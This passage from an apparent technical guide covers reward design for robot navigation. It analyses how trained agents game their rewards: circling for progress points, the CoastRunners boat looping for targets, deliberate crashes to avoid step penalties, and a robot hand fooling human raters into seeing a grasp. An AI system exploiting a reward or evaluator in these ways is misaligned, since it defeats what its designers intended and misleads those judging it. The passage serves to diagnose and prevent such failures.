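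A map of remembered places avoids the problem because a route search adds up the weights of whole links. Leaving the courtyard counts as 9 metres of driving plus the rest of the route, and it doesn't matter that the first 6 metres lead away from the goal. But ReViND can use such a map only where someone has driven the robot before.

In a new place, the robot has to remember where it has been during the current drive. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains a legged robot with such a memory to explore mazes. The robot earns a reward for being in rarely visited parts of the maze, but the reward shrinks the longer it stays in one part. Liang and colleagues reward the robot for getting closer to the goal than it has been before, which it can also do by entering a dead end. They deduct a constant amount for each step, so staying in the dead end lowers the robot's total reward, but the deduction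 doesn't help it find the way out.

A reward that penalises every turn away from the goal would discourage the large turns a robot needs to recover. To avoid this, *X-NavDP* (2026), which trains a navigation policy in simulation for several kinds of robot, sets the progress reward to zero in some cases.

When a robot is stuck in a dead end, the test log shows the distance driven rising while the closest distance to the goal stays the same. A check for standing still can miss this if the robot shuffles along the back wall. In BADGR's off-road tests, Kahn and colleagues ended a run when the robot stopped making progress and was trapped. Other testers should use a similar rule and count these runs separately from collisions.

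### Circling and potential-based shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

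If the reward is 1 point per metre closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, a bicycle riding in a circle of 20-metre radius earns about 40 points per lap. It gets 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and loses no points for moving 40 metres further away on the other. Riding straight to a goal 1 kilometre away earns 1,000 points. The circling bicycle earns the same after 25 laps and can earn more by continuing to circle.

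Deducting a point for every metre the robot moves away from the goal removes this incentive, because the total then depends only on where the drive starts and ends. If the robot loops through distances of 10, 8, 12 and back to 10 metres from the goal, its total is (10 − 8) + (8 − 12) + (12 − 10) = 0.

Discounting upsets this slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving 1 metre closer and then back earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the deduction comes later than the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of shaping reward that corrects for this:

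F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

s is the situation before a step and s′ is the situation after it. γ is the discount factor, not the planner's parameter. The potential Φ is any number the user assigns to a situation, such as minus the distance to the goal. The table compares this form with the two simpler ones for a robot that starts 10 metres from the goal and takes two steps, with γ = 0.9.

| Distance at start and after each step (m) | Forward metres only | Signed progress | Potential-based |
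|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10, 9, 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10, 11, 10 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

The robot earns 1.9 points for standing still, but all three drives earn the same amount, so the shaping reward gives no reason to choose one over another. The potentials between the start and end cancel out, leaving a total of γⁿ × Φ(end) − Φ(start) after n steps. If a drive never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the robot earns 10 points whatever it does. Driving to the goal, where the potential is 0, also earns 10.

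Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are best. The shaping lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that it also lowers the value of any policy by this amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The theorem's converse is that any other form of shaping reward may change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about it. For example, a bonus for staying in the middle of the path may be harmless on one campus but harmful on another.

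The guarantee has limits that matter for navigation:

- **Endings.** The potential has to be zero once a drive ends, even if it ends in a crash. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot crashes 2 metres from the goal after starting 10 metres away. If the potential stays at −2, the robot keeps 8 points of shaping reward, compared with 0 for never having moved. Setting the potential to 0 adds 2 points at the moment of the crash. This looks like a bonus for crashing, but every other drive that ends also gets 10 points in total, so only the collision penalty separates them.
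- **Learning.** The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting without it but with different initial estimates of value. A good potential is therefore a head start, and a bad one is a wrong first guess that the robot has to unlearn. In the courtyard, minus the straight-line distance would be a bad one, and minus the length of the shortest passable route would be much better.
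- **Short horizons.** A planner that looks three seconds ahead compares plans that end in different places, so their shaping rewards differ. The potential then directly affects which plan the robot chooses.
- **The original reward.** If the reward without shaping favours a crash over a long drive, so does the shaped one.

Circling is easy to detect if the log records each reward term separately. A robot that started 100 metres from the goal can't get more than 100 metres closer. If the progress term gives one point per metre and its total is above 100, it has counted some of the same metres more than once.

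Even if the progress term is correct, a robot may also be able to collect reward repeatedly from the same place on the map. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. A boat trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward function can't be judged apart from its environment. On a campus, a checkpoint bonus would cause the same problem if the software reset the checkpoint whenever the robot left it.

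### Loitering and deliberate crashes

A robot may score higher by never reaching the goal if the reward for driving on pleasant ground exceeds the penalty for each step. It may also score higher by crashing if every step is penalized and a crash ends the drive with only a small penalty. The table below compares three versions of the reward for an example in which each step on pavement subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds no bonus, and drives are limited to 200 steps.

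| Drive | Grass +0.25 per step, crash −10 | Grass −0.25 per step, crash −10 | Grass −0.25 per step, crash −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path to the goal, 40 steps | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Across the lawn to the goal, 60 steps | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| Circling on the lawn until time runs out | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Crashing on the first step, on pavement | −11 | −11 | −101 |

The first version favours circling, the second favours an immediate crash, and only the third favours reaching the goal. ReViND's reward avoids the first problem by penalising every step before arrival, on any terrain. A user who wants the robot to prefer grass can make the penalty for grass smaller than the penalty for pavement, but can't reduce it to zero or turn it into a bonus.

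Another way to stop loitering is to give a bonus for arriving that exceeds the discounted total reward for circling forever. If circling earns 0.25 points per step, the bonus must exceed 25 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 250 with a discount factor of 0.999. A user who raises the discount factor to make the robot plan further ahead can therefore introduce loitering without changing the reward.

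Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, saw a related problem when they trained a simulated robot to find a place from which it could see a target. The robot often kept rotating on the spot until it ran out of time after 100 steps. It earned up to 0.2 points per step for facing the target and lost 0.05 for each step. It also earned 10 points for success and lost 10 for a collision or for running out of time.

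A robot that faces the target for 99 steps and then runs out of time scores up to 0.15 × 99 − 10 = 4.85. A typical quick success is worth about 15, including a reward for progress, so a skilled robot does better by moving. But a robot that still collides early in half of its attempts averages about 2.5 points, less than it can get by staying in place. This may be why the behaviour appeared during training even though success earned a higher reward.

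Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 points per step for staying within about 9 centimetres of the same place for more than three steps. Facing the target until time runs out then scores about −43, while the penalty for an immediate collision is still only 10 points. If the robot can't find a way to the target, it therefore scores better by crashing immediately than by waiting. The paper doesn't report that this happened, but the example shows why it is worth rechecking the scores for the other ways a drive can end whenever a penalty is added.

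Freitag and colleagues warn that if the reward includes an energy-saving term, a policy may minimise energy use by staying still and never learn the task.

To prevent deliberate crashes, the collision penalty should exceed the largest total step penalty that a robot could avoid by ending a drive early. With the table's limit of 200 steps, a robot stuck on pavement could avoid losing almost 200 points by crashing, so a collision penalty of 100 isn't enough. The user can raise the collision penalty above 200, or deduct the penalties for all remaining steps when the robot crashes. With the second method, a crash never avoids any step penalties, whatever the collision penalty is.

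*X-NavDP* lets a drive continue after a collision, so the robot keeps losing 0.025 points per simulator step. A drive ends early if the robot is immobile for 12 seconds, and otherwise lasts at most 122 seconds. The robot could therefore avoid up to 110 seconds of step penalties by standing still. *X-NavDP* also penalises the robot for moving less than 20 centimetres in 6 seconds, and this penalty has to be large enough to cancel that gain.

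Loitering shows up in the log as timeouts with a high total reward. Deliberate crashes show up as a total reward that rises during training while drives get shorter and arrivals don't increase. The user can also check for both problems before training by adding up the reward for a few unwanted drives, such as standing still, circling on the best ground and crashing immediately.

### Contact that the label misses

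A collision penalty applies only to collisions that the robot's sensors detect. Suppose a cleaning robot has a contact switch at the front but none at the back, and loses a point whenever the switch closes. By driving backwards, it can hit furniture without losing points.

BADGR's labels could have a similar gap. A robot that pushes slowly into a soft hedge may lose speed too gradually to cause the sudden drop in acceleration and rotation that counts as a collision off-road. The model would then learn to predict no collision from slow contact, and the planner could choose a slow route through the hedge. Kahn and colleagues report no such case.

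A force threshold also lets some contact go unpenalised. *X-NavDP* penalises contact when the force is above 6.5 newtons or rises by more than 2 newtons. A robot that slowly leans on a chair with 6 newtons of force, about the weight of a 600-gram object, would get no penalty. Ignoring light contact may be reasonable for a chair, but probably not for a vase or a person.

Kuhlmann and colleagues measured how much a trained policy can depend on unpenalized contact. They tested their own policy and DD-PPO, an established navigation policy, in a simulator that can let a robot slide along walls. DD-PPO had been trained with sliding allowed. The table shows how often each policy brought the target into view.

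| Test condition | DD-PPO | Kuhlmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and sliding allowed | 93.75% | 92.07% |
| Collisions allowed, no sliding | 74.28% | 90.38% |
| No collisions allowed | 19.61% | 81.49% |

DD-PPO scores slightly better than a policy that lost 10 points for every collision in training when sliding is allowed, but it fails four times out of five when collisions are forbidden, while the other policy keeps most of its success. The comparison between the two policies is somewhat unfair because DD-PPO was trained to reach a position, not to find a view of it. That difference can't explain DD-PPO's drop, though, because the task stays the same down each column. Kuhlmann and colleagues also ran both policies on a real four-legged robot, but compared only the routes.

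*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* deducts 0.5 points for wall contact. According to the paper, a robot trained with a smaller penalty learns to ride along walls, which fails in the 3D simulation, while one trained with a larger penalty stays so far from walls that it never learns to pass through gaps.

A sensor can also register contact where there is none. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) started from a simulator that inferred collisions from LIDAR readings and deducted 100 points for each. The aim was to test robots in areas with sensor noise, but noise added to the LIDAR readings could register as a collision in open space. A robot trained this way might have learned to avoid places where its sensor was unreliable, even if there was nothing to hit, so the paper replaced the collision rule.

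*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) built a sensor fault into a simulation, modelled on failures of motion sensors in real legged robots. The fault gave the robot a bonus of ten times the contact force when it moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough. A robot trained with the bonus did worse on the original reward than one trained without it. The experiment shows that such a fault can mislead a learning algorithm, but it does not measure how often real robots have one.

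To find missed contacts, the tester needs a second measurement that the reward doesn't use, such as video, a temporary bumper around the whole robot, or chalk on the obstacles. If many readings in the sensor's log lie just below the threshold, the robot may have learned how hard it can push without a penalty.

### Prediction errors in the chosen plan

A planner that picks the best of many plans tends to pick one whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose every plan has a true collision risk of 5 per cent, and the predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The table shows the average predicted risk of the plan that looks safest.

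| Number of plans | Predicted risk of the safest-looking plan | Its true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5% |

Although the predictions are right on average for any single plan, they are wrong on average for the plan the robot chooses to drive. Adding more plans has less effect on this error in practice because similar plans have similar errors. Averaging over many plans, as BADGR's planner does, also reduces the error unless γ is so high that one plan gets nearly all the weight.

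The choice does not increase the robot's risk here, because all the plans are equally risky, but it does if the errors are larger in some places than in others. Suppose 100 plans follow a familiar path with a true risk of 3 per cent and a typical error of 0.5 points, and 100 others cross unfamiliar ground with a true risk of 6 per cent and a typical error of 2 points. The lowest predicted risk is then about 1.7 per cent for the path and 1.0 per cent for the unfamiliar ground, so the planner usually picks the unfamiliar ground and doubles the robot's risk.

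One remedy is to add a penalty for uncertainty. If the planner adds one standard deviation to each prediction, the adjusted risk is 2.2 per cent for the best plan on the path and 3.0 per cent for the best plan on the unfamiliar ground, so the robot stays on the path. To estimate the uncertainty, the user can train several networks on the same data with different initial weights and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions usually differ most for situations that are rare in the data.

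The penalty must raise the predicted risk. In the crowd simulations of Serfling and colleagues, greater uncertainty about the positions of the robot and pedestrians lowered the predicted risk instead. The networks may also agree on a wrong answer, for example if none of the training drives included a glass door. If all the ground ahead is unfamiliar, a large penalty may keep the robot from moving.

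Such errors can cause collisions when real robots drive outdoors. When BADGR drove in a new area with a model trained elsewhere, it collided in every trial. Some of those collisions may have happened because the model was wrong about every plan, so choosing a different plan would not have helped. With all 42 hours of training data, however, BADGR drove successfully in three other new places, ranging from a forest to an area with urban buildings, probably because more varied data reduced the model's errors. Kahn and colleagues suggest training policies that are cautious in new environments, but BADGR has no penalty for uncertainty, so its tests can't show how well one would work.

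ReViND uses a stricter remedy. It learns its values only from actions in the recordings, so it doesn't rely on estimates for actions the robot never tried. The same problem can still arise in its route search, because if one link is wrongly estimated to be short, the search can send every nearby route through it. The GPS check helps because it doesn't depend on the learned values.

A tester can detect this problem by comparing predicted and actual collisions on two sets of drives, one with random commands and one with plans the planner chose. The comparison can cover only about the first second of each plan, because the robot replans before it reaches the rest. If the predictions are accurate on the random drives but too low for the chosen plans, the planner's selection among plans is a likely cause. BADGR's training data came from random drives, and testing on those alone would miss the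 problem.

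## Correcting the reward with people's judgments

A reward that works well everywhere its author tried it can still fail somewhere new. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its author wanted, not as the definition of it. They call the written reward the "proxy reward" and the intended one the "true reward".

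"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example set in a simulated world called Lavaland. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward for those, tests it on a map that has both, and is satisfied. Later the robot comes to lava, for which Alice's reward has no sensible value. A terrain classifier trained only on dirt and grass gives meaningless output for lava too. If the shortest route crosses the lava, the robot may well take it. A robot on a campus might have the same problem with wet concrete.

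### Inferring what the author wanted

The method assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward if it makes the robot drive well on her own map, as judged by the true reward:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting drive on Alice's map).

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. With β = 0 she writes weights at random, and with a large β she nearly always writes weights that are among the best. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true weights from the ones she wrote.

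Suppose the robot can reach the target on Alice's map over 10 cells of dirt or 6 cells of grass. She writes −1 per cell of dirt and −3 per cell of grass, and leaves lava at 0. The robot takes the dirt route, which scores −10, while the grass route scores −18. The table shows the probability that Alice would write a reward leading to the dirt route, under three hypotheses about what she wants. It uses β = 0.5 and assumes that half the rewards she could have written lead to each route.

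| True weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True reward of dirt route | True reward of grass route | Probability of such a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −10 | −18 | 98.2% |
| −1, −3, −100 | −10 | −18 | 98.2% |
| −3, −1, 0 | −30 | −6 | 0.0006% |

Alice's reward makes it very unlikely that she prefers grass. But it can't distinguish between the two hypotheses that differ only on lava, because no reward could have taken the robot over lava on a map that had none. If the robot assigned those two equal probability before, it still does. Robots that learn a reward by watching people drive have the same problem, since several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

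The robot has to choose between a shortcut over 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava and a detour over 12 cells of dirt. Under the written reward, the shortcut scores −4 and the detour −12, so a robot that maximizes that reward drives into the lava. A worst-case planner compares the routes by their lowest scores under any hypothesis that is still plausible. These are −204 for the shortcut and −12 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

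Averaging over the hypotheses would be less safe. If the robot also assigns equal probability to a cell of lava being worth +100, the average weight on lava is 0 again, and the robot takes the shortcut even though the worst case is still −204.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. Alice's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, worst-case planning reliably kept it off the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each cell's appearance. The written reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, and worst-case planning still kept the robot off the lava.

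The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the robot could reason only from the classifier's output. This is a concern for systems like CAPs, which rely on trained detectors for events such as doors. BADGR's three events would be a harder case still. Wet concrete is smooth and causes no collision, so uncertainty about the weights would not make the robot avoid it.

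Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed the worst case for each cell separately, which is more cautious than assuming one worst case for the whole route. This also worked better, probably because the robot checks only a sample of hypotheses. With one worst case per route, a single sampled hypothesis has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. The choice of zero point also matters, because a very uncertain robot tends to stay at its starting position if that position counts as zero.

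The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything new, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". A campus robot would refuse a newly laid rubber path for the same reason it refuses wet concrete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, simulated this on grid maps. For each new map, the robot offers several candidate rewards and asks which produces the best behaviour there. It drove optimally after about 40 answers, even with new terrain features appearing along the way. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and a person would find the questions harder. Until the robot had learned enough, it sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

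### Writing one reward for each place

The same reasoning can make the initial reward easier to write. When users tune one reward for many places, a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one place often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the user write a separate reward for each place and had the robot combine them, a method they call independent reward design.

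Suppose the user wants the robot to stay on the path in one courtyard, which any ratio of bumpiness weight to goal weight above 0.4 achieves, and chooses 2. At the sports field, the user wants it to cross the lawn, which any ratio below 0.8 achieves, and chooses 0.1. Neither number works in both places, but the user doesn't have to find one that does, because the robot treats each number only as evidence about good driving in the place it was chosen for. From the two together, it infers that the ratio probably lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If it considers all values in that range equally likely, it plans with the average, 0.6.

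Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Every participant designed both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible route.

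Averaged over the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. On the grid maps, the average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Part of the reduction in regret could have come from the inference rather than splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the single rewards. That helped, but separate rewards still did better.

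The advantage of separate rewards depends on the choice of places. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the task was easy under both methods, and with all five, the user had to balance them all at once under either method. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Places where almost any weights work take little time but give the robot little information, so it helps to include some where the choice is close.

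These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in real use, because the participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, whereas a real user has to decide what good driving looks like in each place. The combined reward also doesn't protect the robot from lava, since the robot plans with the average of the remaining weights. It could use worst-case planning instead, but it would then be excessively cautious in the same way.

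### Learning from answers about camera views

People who can't put a number on their preferences may still recognise a bad turn. *HALO* uses such judgments to train a network that scores driving commands. Annotators look at a view from the robot's camera and the command a human driver gave, then answer five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or driving badly.

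The answers cover about 107,000 frames from public recordings of robots that people steered around a university campus, and 33,000 frames that the researchers recorded themselves. Because the public recordings show almost only good driving, the researchers added about 100 short drives that they stopped just before a collision or another unsafe outcome. Annotators could leave their answers unchanged until something in the scene changed, which saved a good deal of work.

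Software turns each set of answers into a ranking of 25 commands, each combining one of five speeds with one of five turning rates. The driver's command comes first, unless the annotator reported danger, in which case a slower command with a sharp turn replaces it. The network gives each command a score θ, and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible. To get the probability of a ranking, each command's exp(θ) is divided by the sum of exp(θ) over that command and all those ranked below it, and the results are multiplied together. For three commands with scores of 2, 1 and 0, ranked in that order, the probability is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

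The researchers tested the learned reward on a wheeled Husky robot, using it to train a policy offline and as a term in a planner. The table shows success rates, each over ten runs. The two policies used the same learning algorithm, but the hand-written reward had the advantage of laser measurements.

| System | Crosswalk | Pavement in low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
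| Policy trained on the hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Planner with the learned reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Ordinary planner with a laser scanner | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The difference at the crosswalk could be chance, but the other two gaps between the policies are too large to be chance. The camera-based reward was most useful in the corridor, where the laser scanner did not detect the glass. Outdoors, the ordinary planner did at least as well without that reward. The learning algorithm also mattered, since a policy trained on the same learned reward with a different algorithm succeeded in only 10, 70 and 10 per cent of runs.

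The learned reward doesn't include the goal, so a person still has to balance it against goal-reaching by hand. *HALO* keeps the distance and heading weights of the hand-written reward and gives the learned score a weight of 1/5. The paper reports that when the robot hits something, the cause is often unclear, and that a change in the light can make it hit obstacles it avoided before. The robot may also steer around an obstacle and then turn back into it once the obstacle is out of view. A user has to find such faults by running the robot, because the learned reward has no formula to inspect.

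Comparisons between patches of ground are easier to correct. With the system of Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, the user clicks on two patches in an image, marks the better one and sets the strength of the preference, α, between 0 and 1. This corresponds to a cost difference of

ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)),

which is 0.41 for α = 0.2 and 0.85 for α = 0.4. A network then draws a cost map of the surroundings that fits the stated preferences. It learned to do this from artificial landscapes assembled from 12 images of terrain, and it needs no retraining when the preferences change. On aerial maps, its routes had the lowest regret of the tested methods in five of seven environments. A user who sees the robot planning a route over wet concrete can click on the concrete and on the path beside it. Without that click, the cost of the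 concrete is whatever the network infers from its appearance.

People can also express preferences by driving. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) learns which terrain a driver prefers from the path the driver picks from a fixed set at each moment. But *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) cautions that people's routes reflect habit and familiarity as well as the terrain. A driver who never crosses a meadow may be avoiding boggy ground or may just be used to taking the track.

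### Turning requests into weights

Most people would rather say "keep away from me" than label frames. The system of Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues converts such requests into the weights its policy takes as input, in three steps. A vision model describes the scene, including the room, the objects, the lighting and whether people are present. A language model turns the request into a rule in plain English, such as keeping a large distance from people in a kitchen, and stores it. Another language model uses the scene description and the stored rules to set the policy's four weights, each between 0 and 1.

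Sethuraman and colleagues compared the generated weights with weights they had set by hand for 27 scenes. The best language model was off by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44. The worst model's average error on the weight for distance from people was 0.81, almost the full range. With an error that large, a robot could come close to someone who had asked it to stay away. In a separate study, 24 people rated the best model's rules 6.35 out of 7 on average for how easy they were to interpret. The robot did not drive with the resulting weights in that study, so the ratings don't measure whether its driving matched the rules.

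In real drives, five per setting, a Toyota robot did change its behaviour as intended. When asked to stay away from people, it increased its average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket. It also slowed down in all three places, although nobody had asked it to. In the kitchen, its speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second.

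In the kitchen, asking for efficiency shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot again drove at only 0.09 metres per second, so the drive took about 33 seconds instead of 14. The system defines efficiency as a short path, while someone who asks a robot to be efficient probably wants it to arrive sooner. As with weights set by hand, a user has to check how each weight affects the whole drive.

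Describing a new scene and setting the weights takes about 13 seconds. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot travels 2.6 metres before the weights are updated for a person who has just come into view, though the policy keeps avoiding collisions in the meantime. The vision model's description can also include a person who isn't there or omit one who is, and Sethuraman and colleagues say conflicting requests are another likely cause of failure. But users can inspect the stored rules, so they can find and change the one that caused a problem.

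Outdoors, *OVerSeeC* (2026) makes cost maps from satellite images and written preferences, and it is not limited to a fixed list of terrain names. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* compared several kinds of cost map with 356 human drives and found that OVerSeeC's maps led to shortcuts through terrain the drivers had avoided. Some of this difference may come from the drivers' habits, but users should still check the planned route before a robot follows it.

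### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of the task, the measures of success and a simple reward in Python. The language model writes eight variants, then repeatedly modifies and combines them based on their results. Training a robot with every variant would take too long, so the search begins with quick tests and moves on to slower ones.

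For ten rounds, each variant only ranks recorded drives, and it scores well if its ranking agrees with simple rules that put success first, then progress, then collisions. In the next 16 rounds, a small policy trains briefly with each variant, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Only the last three rounds use full training runs of 10 million steps. One search cost $4.81, compared with $18.02 for another automatic method.

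In a simulated crowd of up to 20 people, replacing a hand-written reward with the final one raised success from 89.4 to 93.2 per cent and cut collisions from 7.9 to 4.5 per cent. The network and training procedure were the same, so the gain came from the reward. But the robot spent more of its time where people were about to walk, 7.7 per cent instead of 4.2. Someone running a robot in a hospital might prefer the hand-written reward. The search measured these intrusions in its later rounds, but the language model's output determined how much they counted relative to reaching the goal. Anyone using such a search still has to make that judgment, either by telling the language model how to rank the results or by choosing among the finished rewards.

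The code also needs checking, including the code that the search starts from. In the starting function printed in the appendix, the reward for an ordinary step is

2 × (distance of the previous position from the start − length of the last step).

The goal doesn't appear in this term, although the paper describes this kind of term as guiding the robot to the goal. A robot that stands still 5 metres from its starting point, in any direction, earns 10 points per step, the same as the one-off reward for arriving. The function also uses the last entry of the robot's position, its y-coordinate, as the robot's radius, so at y = 6 metres the robot counts as having arrived when it is still almost 6 metres from the goal.

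The printed code may differ from the code that ran, and the later variants may have corrected both errors. Zhao, Hua and colleagues did eventually get better driving. But anyone can find such errors in a few minutes by testing the function with a parked robot and a few made-up positions. With a learned network, the same tests would show a wrong score but not what caused it.

### Choosing between the methods

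The table compares what each method requires from a person, how it handles terrain that nobody anticipated, and how a person can correct the result.

| Method | What the person provides | Unfamiliar terrain | Reading and correcting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | One reward and the map used to test it | The robot avoids it, even if it is harmless | Readable as a range of weights; more answers narrow the range |
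| One reward per place | A few weights for each of about five places | No extra caution | Readable weights; the user can add another place |
| Answers about camera views | Labels for about 140,000 frames | The network guesses | Not readable; needs new labels and retraining |
| Clicks on patches of ground | A few clicks | The network guesses until someone clicks on it | Visible cost map; changes without retraining |
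| Spoken requests | A sentence | Depends on the scene description | Readable rules; changes within seconds |
| Code from a language model | A task description and measures of success | No extra caution unless the code provides it | Readable code; changes require retraining |

Writing one reward per place is probably the best starting point for someone who already has a planner with three or four terms. It needs no new sensors or labels, and the result is still a set of weights that the earlier checks can test. Learning from camera views makes sense when the existing events don't capture the problem, as with glass walls or how people expect a robot to use a crosswalk. Spoken requests suit a robot whose users change often, if the policy was trained on the objectives those users care about.

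### A learned reward is also a proxy

A reward learned from people's judgments is still a stand-in for what they want, and a robot can exploit its errors just as it exploits those in a badly written formula. People's judgments can themselves be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

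Recent evidence supports the objection, although most of it comes from robot arms. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 learned evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked complete attempts well, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far along an attempt was more closely than whether the task was getting done. None of the 27 indicated when the video lacked the camera view needed to judge this. In navigation, a reward with the first fault might keep rising while a robot drives towards the wrong building.

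*CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots against learned visual rewards and used the simulator's data to check what they did. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Pulling the upper drawer further open counted as a wrong-object failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite the study for the finding that such training can raise the number of wrong-object failures along with the success rate, so a user who looked only at the success rate would have missed the failures.

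One reply is that how accurate a reward must be depends on its use. A reward used to pick the best of a few finished routes only has to rank those routes correctly. A policy trained on that reward for millions of steps has far more chances to exploit its errors, and a planner that scores thousands of plans falls in between. This is a reason to use a learned reward to choose among routes that an ordinary planner has already found safe, at least until the reward has been tested thoroughly.

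Another approach is to show the reward model more bad behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues for this and gives a vision model examples with known scores and written descriptions of failures to look out for. It presents the video frames in random order so that the model can't just give later frames higher scores. The near-collisions in *HALO* serve a similar purpose. Both help mainly with failures that someone has thought of.

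Inverse reward design offers a different kind of protection, because the robot doesn't settle on one reward when the evidence fits several. But it works only if the hypotheses include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of terrain features. If those features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to what Alice wants, and the robot could become confident in a wrong reward.
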